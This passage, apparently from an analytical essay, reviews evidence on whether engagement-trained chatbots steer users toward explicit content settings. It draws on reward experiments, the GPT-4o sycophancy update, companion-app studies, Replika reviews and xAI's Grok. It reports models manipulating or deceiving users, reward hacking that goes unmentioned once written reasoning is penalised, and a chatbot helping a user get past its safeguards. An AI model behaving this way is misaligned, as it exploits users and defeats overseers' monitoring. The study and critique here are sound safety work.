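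These tests included no gullible patients or failed bookings, the situations in which the model had learned to behave differently. A developer can do better by inspecting conversations like those used in training, but outside auditors rarely have them.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it planned to endorse a man's return to methamphetamine partly "to keep him coming back to therapy". Training had rewarded single ratings and never counted return visits, even though this reasoning sounds like an engagement motive. The researchers had also used an extreme prompt that repeatedly pressed the model to explain its motives. The written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of why the model acted as it did.

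### How much the simulation can support

Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a model could learn in training to identify even a small minority of users who rate the way the simulation assumes. That fairly supports the claim that such behaviour *can* emerge, but it doesn't show how often it does. The researchers acknowledge this, since a real booking tool doesn't fail every time and risky decisions don't reliably put people in a good mood.

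Concurrent work by Wen and colleagues offers some supporting evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues describe it as showing that ordinary training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and programming questions. Those evaluators were harder to exploit than users in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

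The conversations also had only one or two chatbot replies. In theory, the gain from a hint grows with the number of messages that follow, so longer conversations should produce more steering. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, which is plausible, but it means their work did not test the prediction about long conversations.

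The models are also old. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026), Cawley reported on findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model that has learned not to cheat might also resist learning to lie about bookings, but that would help less against an accurate, friendly mention of a setting, which hardly resembles cheating.

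### Chai's experiments with real users

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its researchers openly rewarded engagement and tested the results on live users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a small scoring model that learned from past conversations to predict, for example, whether the user would keep chatting after a given reply. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

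In a 30-day trial, the company gave separate groups of new users the same chatbot, either with one of three such scoring models or with none. The percentages are relative to the version without a scoring model, so a 30% increase in retention could mean that 13 users in 100 were active on day 30 instead of 10.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
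| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that prolonged conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. Knowing that a company rewards "engagement" is therefore not enough to predict what it will reinforce. If an explicit mode made individual chats longer but made people less likely to return, a company that rewards length would favour unlocking it, while one that rewards retention would not.

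Engagement signals also worked better than ratings at lengthening conversations. Users had given four stars, the top mark, to 84% of the messages they rated, so the ratings did little to separate good replies from excellent ones. Scoring models trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by 1% to 10%. In a separate test, a model trained on 12 million records of whether people kept chatting lengthened conversations by about 51%. A company would therefore have a sound technical reason to switch from ratings to engagement signals.

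Choosing among four replies is a mild form of pressure, because it can only select from what the chatbot would already write. If the chatbot mentions a content setting in 1% of its replies, at least one of four candidates will contain a mention about 3.9% of the time, so even a scoring model that always ranked mentions highest could raise the rate only about fourfold. With 16 candidates, the limit is about 15%. Retraining the chatbot on the selected replies removes the limit, because each round starts from the rate the last one reached. Irvine and colleagues named this retraining as their next aim.

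They measured length, retention and requests for a new reply, but not what the winning replies contained, so it is still unknown whether those replies were funnier, more romantic or more violent. Their results show that a company can substantially raise engagement among real people by rewarding it, even with a fairly crude method.

### Models tuned to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined how training on audience feedback changed the content that models wrote. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. They then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second variant of the training, the model also learned to predict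 what the audience thought of each version.

The trained models usually beat the originals by a few points. GPT-4o then checked the texts for five kinds of harmful content. These are the percentages of texts it flagged before training and after the second variant.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
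| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular, so winning approval does not have to make content worse.

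The paper's headline figures need care because they combine results from different training variants and models. El and Zou pair "a 6.3% increase in sales", which means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the original, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training variant. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more popular, yet the share with misrepresentations rose under both variants, which is hard to explain as a side effect of greater popularity.

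The most useful result for content settings comes from a check with human participants, who preferred the trained model's pitches to the original Llama model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience had favoured the trained model in 55.9% of contests, so training on simulated people produced text that persuaded real people about as well. If this also holds for conversations, a chatbot could learn effective hints before any customer had seen one.

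### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a change in a major product. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Those last three behaviours are similar to the therapy chatbot's. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

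OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes, including to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change seemed beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no comparison with a version that lacked only the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy the ratings caused.

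Its first explanation, a few days earlier, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The therapy experiment also used short-term feedback, with one rating right after each reply. Neither case involved a model acting to earn later rewards, which hinting about a setting would require.

The launch decision may be more instructive than the training. Automated tests looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model because trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

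A version that steered people toward an opt-in setting would be harder to stop at this stage. Testers noticed the update's tone because it came through in ordinary conversation. They might well miss a suggestion that appears only in the third week of a romance, and the version would score better in the user trial if people enjoyed what they unlocked. The sycophancy tests OpenAI plans to add would help only if the steering involved flattery.

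### Penalising what the model admits

If a chatbot writes out its reasoning, a developer could penalise the model whenever that reasoning includes a plan to raise the setting. A training run at Google suggests how this might go wrong.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google tracked reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

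If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start (about 11 silent and 89 open), there were 126 by the end (46 silent and 80 open). Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. So pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run. But this run was small and separate from any production model, and the task was not conversation with users.

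*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar mismatch that arose in a different way. The models were trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. They still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

The booking filter and the pressure on the reasoning in Google's run both suppressed the visible part of a behaviour while the rest continued. A developer who finds "mention mature mode so the user stays longer" in a chatbot's reasoning has learned something valuable about the reward. If the developer penalises that sentence, the chatbot might still mention mature mode but stop writing down why. It would be better to leave the reasoning alone and correct the reward, for example by removing the extra credit for unlocked messages.

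### An experiment with an actual switch

Researchers could test steering directly by adding a content setting that starts switched off to the training loop that Williams and colleagues used. The chatbot's instructions would explain the setting, and simulated users would differ in their taste in fiction, patience with suggestions and likelihood of looking through a menu. Once a user unlocked the setting, it would stay on in later conversations, so early hints could earn the chatbot rewards for weeks.

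The experiment should have three versions, with unlocked scenes earning higher ratings than locked ones in the first, the same ratings in the second, and lower ratings in the third. If hints became more common only in the first version, the difference in reward would be the likely cause. If they became more common in all three, the model might just be learning to talk about its features. If the model discouraged people from unlocking in the third version, that would parallel the booking assistant's remarks about the weather.

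Unlike a trial with customers, a simulation lets researchers put the same user through the same month twice, with a different chatbot each time. Suppose 20 of 100 simulated users unlock the setting with a chatbot that mentions it only when asked, and 26 unlock it with the trained chatbot. The total rises by six, but if only 18 users unlocked the setting both times, the trained chatbot caused eight unlocks and prevented two. The researchers would need to repeat each month several times, because a simulated user's decision can also change by chance.

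Researchers should also count hints before training. If the chatbot never mentions the setting unprompted at that stage, a null result might mean only that training had nothing to reinforce. Starting some runs with a chatbot that occasionally hints at the setting would separate that explanation from a lack of incentive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for the next step, measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common. It could help distinguish hints that spread because users enjoyed them from hints that spread because they led to unlocked scenes.

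The judge would need narrower criteria than whether a reply is harmful, such as whether the user had requested anything the setting blocks and whether the chatbot brought up the setting before the user did. These criteria would still miss a chatbot that only made its scenes more suggestive, so the researchers would also have to compare how often users reached the limit.

The prompt determines how willing a simulated user is to act on a hint, so measuring the size of the effect requires real people. Adults could agree to use a writing app for a month without knowing which version of the chatbot they had, and learn the study's purpose afterwards. Strong language would be a sensible setting to test first, because an unwanted unlock would do little harm and participants could easily reverse it.

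## Companion chatbots in use: experiments, user reviews and chat logs

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and many of their users return daily. If chatbots steer people toward a content setting, companion apps are a likely place to find it, because conversations can run very long and some apps sell romantic or sexual material as a paid upgrade. Nobody appears to have randomly varied whether a companion mentions such an upgrade, but researchers have tested how companions respond when people try to leave, read complaints about one app's chatbot making sexual advances, and analysed the chat logs of people who say chatbots harmed them.

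### Saying goodbye to a companion

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user says goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "ttyl", and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

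The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying it had to go. Two of the researchers then marked the replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking. They marked 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The published average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31% (374 of 1,200 replies).

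In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In another 13%, it described using force, such as grabbing the user's arm.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, developers' instructions or something else made the chatbots behave this way. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create Character.ai's characters, and a user who writes a jealous boyfriend will get a chatbot that objects to goodbyes, whatever replies the company rewards. Chai also complicates any simple link between engagement and manipulation, because its researchers had openly selected replies that kept people chatting, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any.

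To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them that their required time was over and had them send a ready-made goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, with Jessie's plain goodbye worded more coolly, and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

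| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

People stayed longest after a curiosity hook, which promised them one more thing. The paper's headline claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" is based on the number of messages, which was close to zero at baseline. Measured by time, engagement rose by 82 seconds.

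In ordinary use the average gain would be much smaller. If 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contain a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, such replies appear in about 4% to 9% of conversations. The five tactics added 44 seconds on average, so they would lengthen the average conversation by two to four seconds. This estimate is rough because the farewell rates and the manipulation rates come from different sets of chatbots. The people who talk most would also get a disproportionate share of these replies, because they say goodbye more often.

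Some of the effect probably comes from ordinary politeness. A plain goodbye ends the exchange, but people who hear that there is one more thing will politely ask what it is. A harmless question at the same moment, such as whether to save the story, might also have kept people for some of those 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues didn't include one, so their experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of an unfinished exchange.

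### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

The evidence suggests that people did not stay because they were having a better time, so enjoyment is no reason to think "manipulation" too harsh a word. After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie replied. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for any of the effect. Curiosity was linked to staying longer after the curiosity hook. Anger was linked to sending more messages and more words but not to staying longer, which would fit people sending a short retort.

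Analyses like these are fairly weak, because nobody assigned participants to feel angry or curious, and people who had kept chatting may have remembered the moment differently. Another experiment with 1,160 people gives better evidence because it compared average feelings between randomly assigned groups. Enjoyment was 56 to 58 out of 100 whether people got the hook or a plain goodbye, but curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher with the hook. The hook also worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so users didn't need much of a relationship with the chatbot for it to work.

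The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. 43% of participants answered politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

If a company rewards its chatbot for messages or session length, the curiosity hook earns that reward within seconds. Training would not need to link the hook to rewards in later conversations, as it would for a hint about a setting. The experiment therefore shows that one sentence from a chatbot can change what people do next, but it provides little evidence on whether companion apps have learned to act for a later reward.

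The last column of the table bears more directly on the theory, in which a hint is worth using when its effect on behaviour outweighs the annoyance it causes. The curiosity hook caused no measurable wish to quit the app, though people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Begging and grabbing held people for less time and put them off a good deal. As in the identity theft experiment, the subtler tactic provoked less backlash.

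A companion could use the same opening to promote a setting, by saying "Before you go, there's a side of me you haven't seen." Many people would probably ask what it meant, but asking takes a second and commits them to nothing, so it is unknown how many would then unlock anything.

### Changing an opinion and flipping a switch

A much longer experiment found that a chatbot had very little influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

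Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

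This study is the best evidence against assuming that a chatbot can gradually talk its users into anything, because it covered two months of real use and found only a tiny effect. Getting users to unlock content could still be easier than changing their opinions.

A survey can miss a brief change in users' tastes that has a lasting effect on their settings, because a setting stays on after one click. For example, a companion's remarks might make explicit scenes seem appealing for an evening, with the feeling gone by morning. A survey at the end of eight weeks would show no change in users' tastes. But if each user had a 1 in 200 chance of switching the setting on during each of 40 such evenings, 18% would have it on by the end.

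The covert chatbot also argued against views that people already held. Many users have no settled view on an explicit mode, and the experiments on defaults suggest that such people are the easiest to influence. The chatbot could argue only when an economic policy came up, whereas romance comes up in a companion app all the time.

A chatbot can also steer users openly in a single sentence, such as "I could write this more explicitly if you turned on mature mode." Users don't know the suggestion is coming, so they can't avoid it by declining a persuasive conversation. But an open suggestion is easier to refuse than a covert one, and the 21-point figure comes from a whole conversation devoted to persuading someone, so it would poorly predict the effect of a passing remark.

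An unlock may also require proof of age or a subscription, while telling a survey that you have changed your mind requires neither. Experiments with real money are therefore a useful check, and their results differ. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did. Its 572 participants included those who acted as the human advisers. The others decided how to split a £97 lottery prize they might win between themselves and a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, a human adviser or nobody.

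The most likely reason for the difference is that a canvasser is trying to raise money, while an adviser helps someone decide. If so, a chatbot that answers questions about a setting even-handedly may have little effect on who unlocks it, while a chatbot trained to get people to unlock it could have a large effect.

### Replika's blurred pictures

The closest thing to a direct report of steering comes from user complaints about Replika, a companion app that Luka launched in 2017. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of the app from the US Google Play Store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023.

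The researchers removed very short and very long reviews, then used software to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240 of the flagged reviews and analysed the other 800.

In 177 of the 800 complaints, the chatbot persisted after the user had objected. Another 106 described unwanted photos or requests for them. Namvarpour and colleagues placed 93 complaints, or 11.6%, in a category they called "Seductive Marketing Scheme", in which the chatbot began romantic or sexual talk and the app then offered a subscription to continue it. Those 93 make up about a fifth of the 483 complaints that were specific enough to classify by context.

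Several reviewers described a blurred picture of someone recognisably nude or in underwear, followed by an advertisement for the premium plan. One reviewer's companion offered such pictures at the seventh message, explaining that it had missed the reviewer. Another reviewer complained that the companion tried to sell a $110 subscription before saying hello.

This closely matches what the theory predicts. Replika's chatbot steers the conversation toward explicit content the user hasn't asked for, the conversation runs into a limit, and the app's interface shows the user how to remove it. Luka also earned money directly from each unlock, whereas Priya's imaginary chatbot gained only better ratings.

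Some reviewers had also chosen a setting that should have prevented the advances. Replika let users pick a relationship, such as friend, mentor or romantic partner, and paying users could choose options such as sibling. One reviewer picked "brother" to avoid flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway. Others had paid for the romantic option and still found the chatbot far more sexual than they wanted. The app apparently treated choosing romance as consent to any sexual content.

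### Why the complaints give no rate

The 93 complaints are 0.26% of the negative reviews and 0.06% of all the reviews collected. Neither figure estimates the share of users who had the experience, because most people never review an app, and those who do are often unusually pleased or annoyed.

The sorting process also lost relevant reviews. Namvarpour and colleagues removed reviews longer than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words), partly to save money on the automated step. Long reviews have the most room to describe flirtation followed by a limit and then a sales offer. Human readers then checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged, so nobody knows how many complaints the model missed in the full set.

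The most important gap is that the study left out positive reviews. Someone who saw a blurred picture, subscribed and enjoyed the result would probably have left a good review or none. The 93 complaints are evidence about c in the inequality, the annoyance a hint causes. They provide almost no evidence about δ, the share of people a hint persuades, because a very effective sales pitch could draw as many complaints as a useless one.

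The study doesn't establish the cause either, though the timing is suggestive. According to an update log compiled by users, Replika's avatars began sending selfies around September 2022, and at first only female avatars sent erotic ones. Complaints about sexual behaviour surged, peaking at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies too. Early in 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka restricted erotic roleplay, and the complaints fell sharply.

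Complaints about Replika rose when the company added a sexual feature and fell when it restricted sexual content. This suggests that product decisions had a considerable effect, but press coverage of the chatbot's behaviour grew over the same months and may have encouraged people to complain. The restriction also removed content that some users had wanted, and De Freitas and colleagues note that some of these users described a reaction like grief.

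### Votes on Replika's replies

A blurred picture with a price attached is almost certainly a deliberate design choice. The unwanted flirting around it could have come from the designers, the model's initial training text, or later training on users' reactions.

As of August 2021, Replika ran on an in-house version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that Luka had fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a Reddit post about the model by Eugenia Kuyda, then Luka's chief executive. Replika invited users to vote replies up or down, so votes were probably part of that feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues think the switch to this less constrained model may have contributed to the rise in complaints.

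Kuyda's account establishes that users' reactions could shape the model's behavior, but not that users rewarded flirting or that flirting spread because it sold subscriptions. Those two mechanisms are different, since a model trained only on votes would learn to flirt if enough voters liked it, even if nobody paid. A company that rewarded sales could encourage flirting that most users disliked.

Votes could also explain a common complaint in the reviews, that downvoting the chatbot's advances changed nothing. Suppose 65 of every 100 users vote flirtatious replies up and 35 vote them down. If the company pools the votes and trains one model on them, flirting becomes more common for all 100. One person's downvotes have almost no effect among millions, even though that person saw the button as a way to correct their own companion. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research finding that Replika's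 main users were young men, and warn that a chatbot tuned to one group's feedback may suit other people badly.

Some paying customers reported in reviews that the advances continued after they subscribed. If the advances had been purely a sales tactic, they should have stopped at that point, particularly for someone who had paid for the chatbot to act as a sibling. The model may by then have been flirting with users in general, whatever the original cause.

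These findings concern a small model from several years ago. Newer companions, such as Grok's, run on far more capable models, which should be better at detecting when a user wants a friend and at timing upgrade offers.

### Romance in long conversations

Chat logs contain the conversation itself, not only what a user chose to describe in a review, but people rarely share them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the conversations were with ChatGPT rather than a companion app, though many users had come to treat it as a companion.

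The researchers had one of Google's Gemini models label each message using 28 categories, such as whether the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They estimated that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the conversation continued for more than twice as many messages on average as after a message without it. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the conversation continued for more than 50% longer.

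If romance causes conversations to double in length, a company that rewards length has a strong incentive to encourage romance. In the worked example, an unlock that extended a conversation from 10 remaining messages to 13 was enough to make a hint worthwhile. But the same correlation would appear if long conversations led to romance. A user who intends to talk all night has more time to become affectionate, and may have opened the chat for that purpose. Loneliness could also cause both the affection and the long conversation.

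The figure is even harder to interpret because Moore and colleagues adjusted for each message's relative position in the conversation. If that means the fraction of the conversation already past, a message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages left, and one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 left. Comparing the number of messages left is then much the same as comparing total lengths. The result would show that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, not that conversations grow longer after them.

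Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that such topics "could promote or result from" excessive use. In their conclusion, they state that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, but the data support only the abstract's more cautious wording.

The sample also limits the finding. The researchers recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Nearly half of all the messages came from two people's chats. The automatic labels matched the majority view of human readers 78% of the time, in a test that deliberately included many messages the model had flagged. Moore and colleagues present the logs as describing these 19 people, not chatbot users in general.

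A company could test these explanations by randomly assigning some consenting adults a slightly less romantic version of its companion and comparing how long they and the other participants talk. The change should shorten conversations if romance makes them longer, but have little effect if long conversations merely give romance time to develop.

### Who brought it up

Whether a chatbot steers people toward sexual content depends partly on who raises the subject. Moore and colleagues come close to answering this with data on romantic interest. They found that chatbots tended to return users' affection rather than discourage it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

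This doesn't establish that users began it, because the 7.4 figure would count a user's declaration of love at message 60 the same way even if it was a reply to the chatbot's at message 58. The researchers did not publish a count of who went first. The same group has examined whether the user or the chatbot tends to drive delusional beliefs forward, but no log study seems to have counted who first raises sexual content.

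Counting explicit messages could misidentify who initiated sexual content. If a companion spends 20 messages describing candlelight and a slipping strap, and the user then writes the first explicit line, the user would be counted as the initiator. A companion with memory could also have introduced the subject weeks earlier. A useful study would grade messages from neutral to explicit and record who moved the conversation up each step, across all of a user's conversations. It would also need logs from ordinary users, since people who came to harm may have had unusual conversations.

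In one of the 19 logs, a user who repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay with the chatbot asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into later conversations, refining it over time. This isn't steering as defined here, because the user asked for the message. But it shows that a chatbot can help someone get past a limit when there is no setting to switch on, and that the company then has no record of an opt-in.

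### What users notice

People may resist steering more easily if they recognise it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed eleven short scenarios to 34 adults aged 18 to 29. Each scenario had two possible chatbot replies, only one of which contained a manipulative tactic. Participants said whether either reply seemed manipulative or deceptive.

Sexual intimacy was one of the tactics they recognised most often (31 of 34). But in that scenario a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old, which almost anyone would object to, so the result doesn't show whether an adult would object to a companion that flirts with them. Thirty-one also recognised unrequested product recommendations in an answer about bedroom lighting. Only 19 noticed padding that prolonged the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery.

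A chatbot's suggestion to switch on an explicit mode could resemble either the product recommendations or the flattery, depending on its phrasing. A suggestion that includes a price and a product name looks like an advertisement, and many of Replika's reviewers recognised it as one. If a character says it wishes it could tell the user more, the suggestion sounds like part of the story. Shi and colleagues found that participants often missed tactics that resembled a chatbot's ordinary politeness. A few who did recognise a tactic accepted it or even preferred it, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

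These recognition rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. Participants saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, and the interviewer had asked them to look for manipulation. Someone using a companion app sees only one reply, from a character they like. Most participants were also students or recent graduates, and many studied computing.

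## How companies have moved content limits under engagement pressure

Users of an AI companion cannot see the instructions behind its replies or how the company measures use. Reporters and outside testers have uncovered some of this information at xAI, which loosened Grok's limits on sexual material during 2025. That year, OpenAI promised to let verified adults generate erotica with ChatGPT, but it has not done so.

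The evidence on xAI comes from documents, public statements and anonymous accounts from employees. The documents are much better evidence of what people at the company wrote and built than of what Grok learned from its users.

### Seconds of use at xAI

The fullest account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, published in the Washington Post in early 2026. It draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social media site X. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

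After leaving a government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices. According to two unnamed people, he repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings called "user active seconds," which tracked how long people spent conversing with Grok. At the time, Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps.

Measuring use in seconds favours long conversations over quick answers. Suppose one person asks Grok four factual questions and spends 30 seconds on each, for a total of 120 seconds, while another talks to a companion for 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds. Both may be equally satisfied. If engineers made Grok twice as fast at answering factual questions, the first person's total would fall to 60 seconds. A team that wanted to raise total seconds of use would have good reason to build companions and to loosen any limit that cut their conversations short.

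A staff waiver supports the claim that xAI was preparing for more sexual material. In spring 2025 the company asked the staff who help shape Grok's replies to sign the waiver, which accepted exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Some employees concluded that xAI would produce whatever attracted users. The waiver doesn't establish that motive, because a company that wanted its staff to filter out sexual material would need a similar form.

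Three unnamed employees said xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, to avoid teaching the chatbot how to make it. Two said this had changed by summer 2025. An unnamed employee who worked on Grok's audio said the team regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations.

These changes affected what Grok could produce. Training a model to write erotica doesn't take away anyone's choice, so whether users still chose to see it depends on how they reached it.

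### What switched on Grok's explicit modes

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) describes the controls in detail. The American nonprofit, which reviews media for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and 22 January 2026 using accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds on free and paid plans.

Grok had a default chat and other modes, including "romantic", "sexy" and "unhinged". It also had companions, animated characters with their own personalities, some of them for adults only. Users had to pick a mode or a companion, so these were opt-in in the ordinary sense. Grok also has not-safe-for-work settings. Siddiqui and colleagues quote a public statement in which Musk said that, with these enabled in the United States, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans".

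The mobile app asked for a birth date during sign-up, and anyone who entered an adult one could access all the content, including the adult options. The website didn't ask for a birth date. Because the app asked only at sign-up, a user who later became curious about an adult companion could start talking to it within a few seconds.

Grok's default was also permissive. Common Sense Media found that, unless Kids Mode was on, Grok gave users access to all kinds of adult content with few restrictions. Kids Mode is a restriction that users opt in to, like ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" switch for adults. The Grok account on X, which people use by tagging it in a post, operated under weaker content rules than the app. Much of Grok's explicit use may therefore have involved no unlocking, so the amount of explicit traffic does not measure how many people switched something on.

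Good Rudi, a red panda, was the only companion available to users who gave an age under 18. In testing, it began replying in the voices of the adult companions during long conversations, with explicit sexual content, even when Kids Mode was on. None of the usual explanations for a setting that stops being the user's choice fits this result, because no default had changed, no screen had pushed the tester, and nobody had unlocked anything.

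The testers were looking for failures, so their result shows that this could happen but not how often it did. If it was common, anything that lengthened conversations would also have made their content less restricted, and a count of switched-on settings would not have shown the change.

### Instructions for Ani

Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained and verified source code from the Grok website that contained Ani's instructions. These told the chatbot to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", be extremely jealous and possessive, and be willing to "go full Literotica", a reference to a website for erotic stories. Another companion's instructions called for a connection that left users "breathless and wanting more right now". A third was to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

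This is the strongest evidence in the xAI case because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or grievances. It also matches outside testing by Common Sense Media, which reported that Ani "steers chats toward sexual content" and that companions acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends.

Some of the instructions can be read innocently. Many people enjoy jealous characters in fiction, and a good host also asks a question when conversation stalls. None of the quoted lines is an instruction to mention a setting or a subscription. The user had already picked an adult companion by the time Ani turned a chat sexual, so there may have been no further content to unlock.

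Someone might choose Ani for her looks, her voice or some company in the evening, and prefer to leave sex out of it. Grok treated choosing the character as choosing explicit content, much as Replika had apparently treated choosing a romantic partner as consent to anything sexual. Under the counterfactual test, the choice was user-driven if the user wanted explicit talk from the start, but a user who wanted only company got explicit talk because somebody at xAI had written it into the character.

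Jealousy may not be an effective way to keep users in a conversation, since needy replies worked less well than replies that made users curious in the experiment on goodbyes. A model trained only to increase the time users spend might well have dropped the jealousy.

### Streaks, levels and notifications

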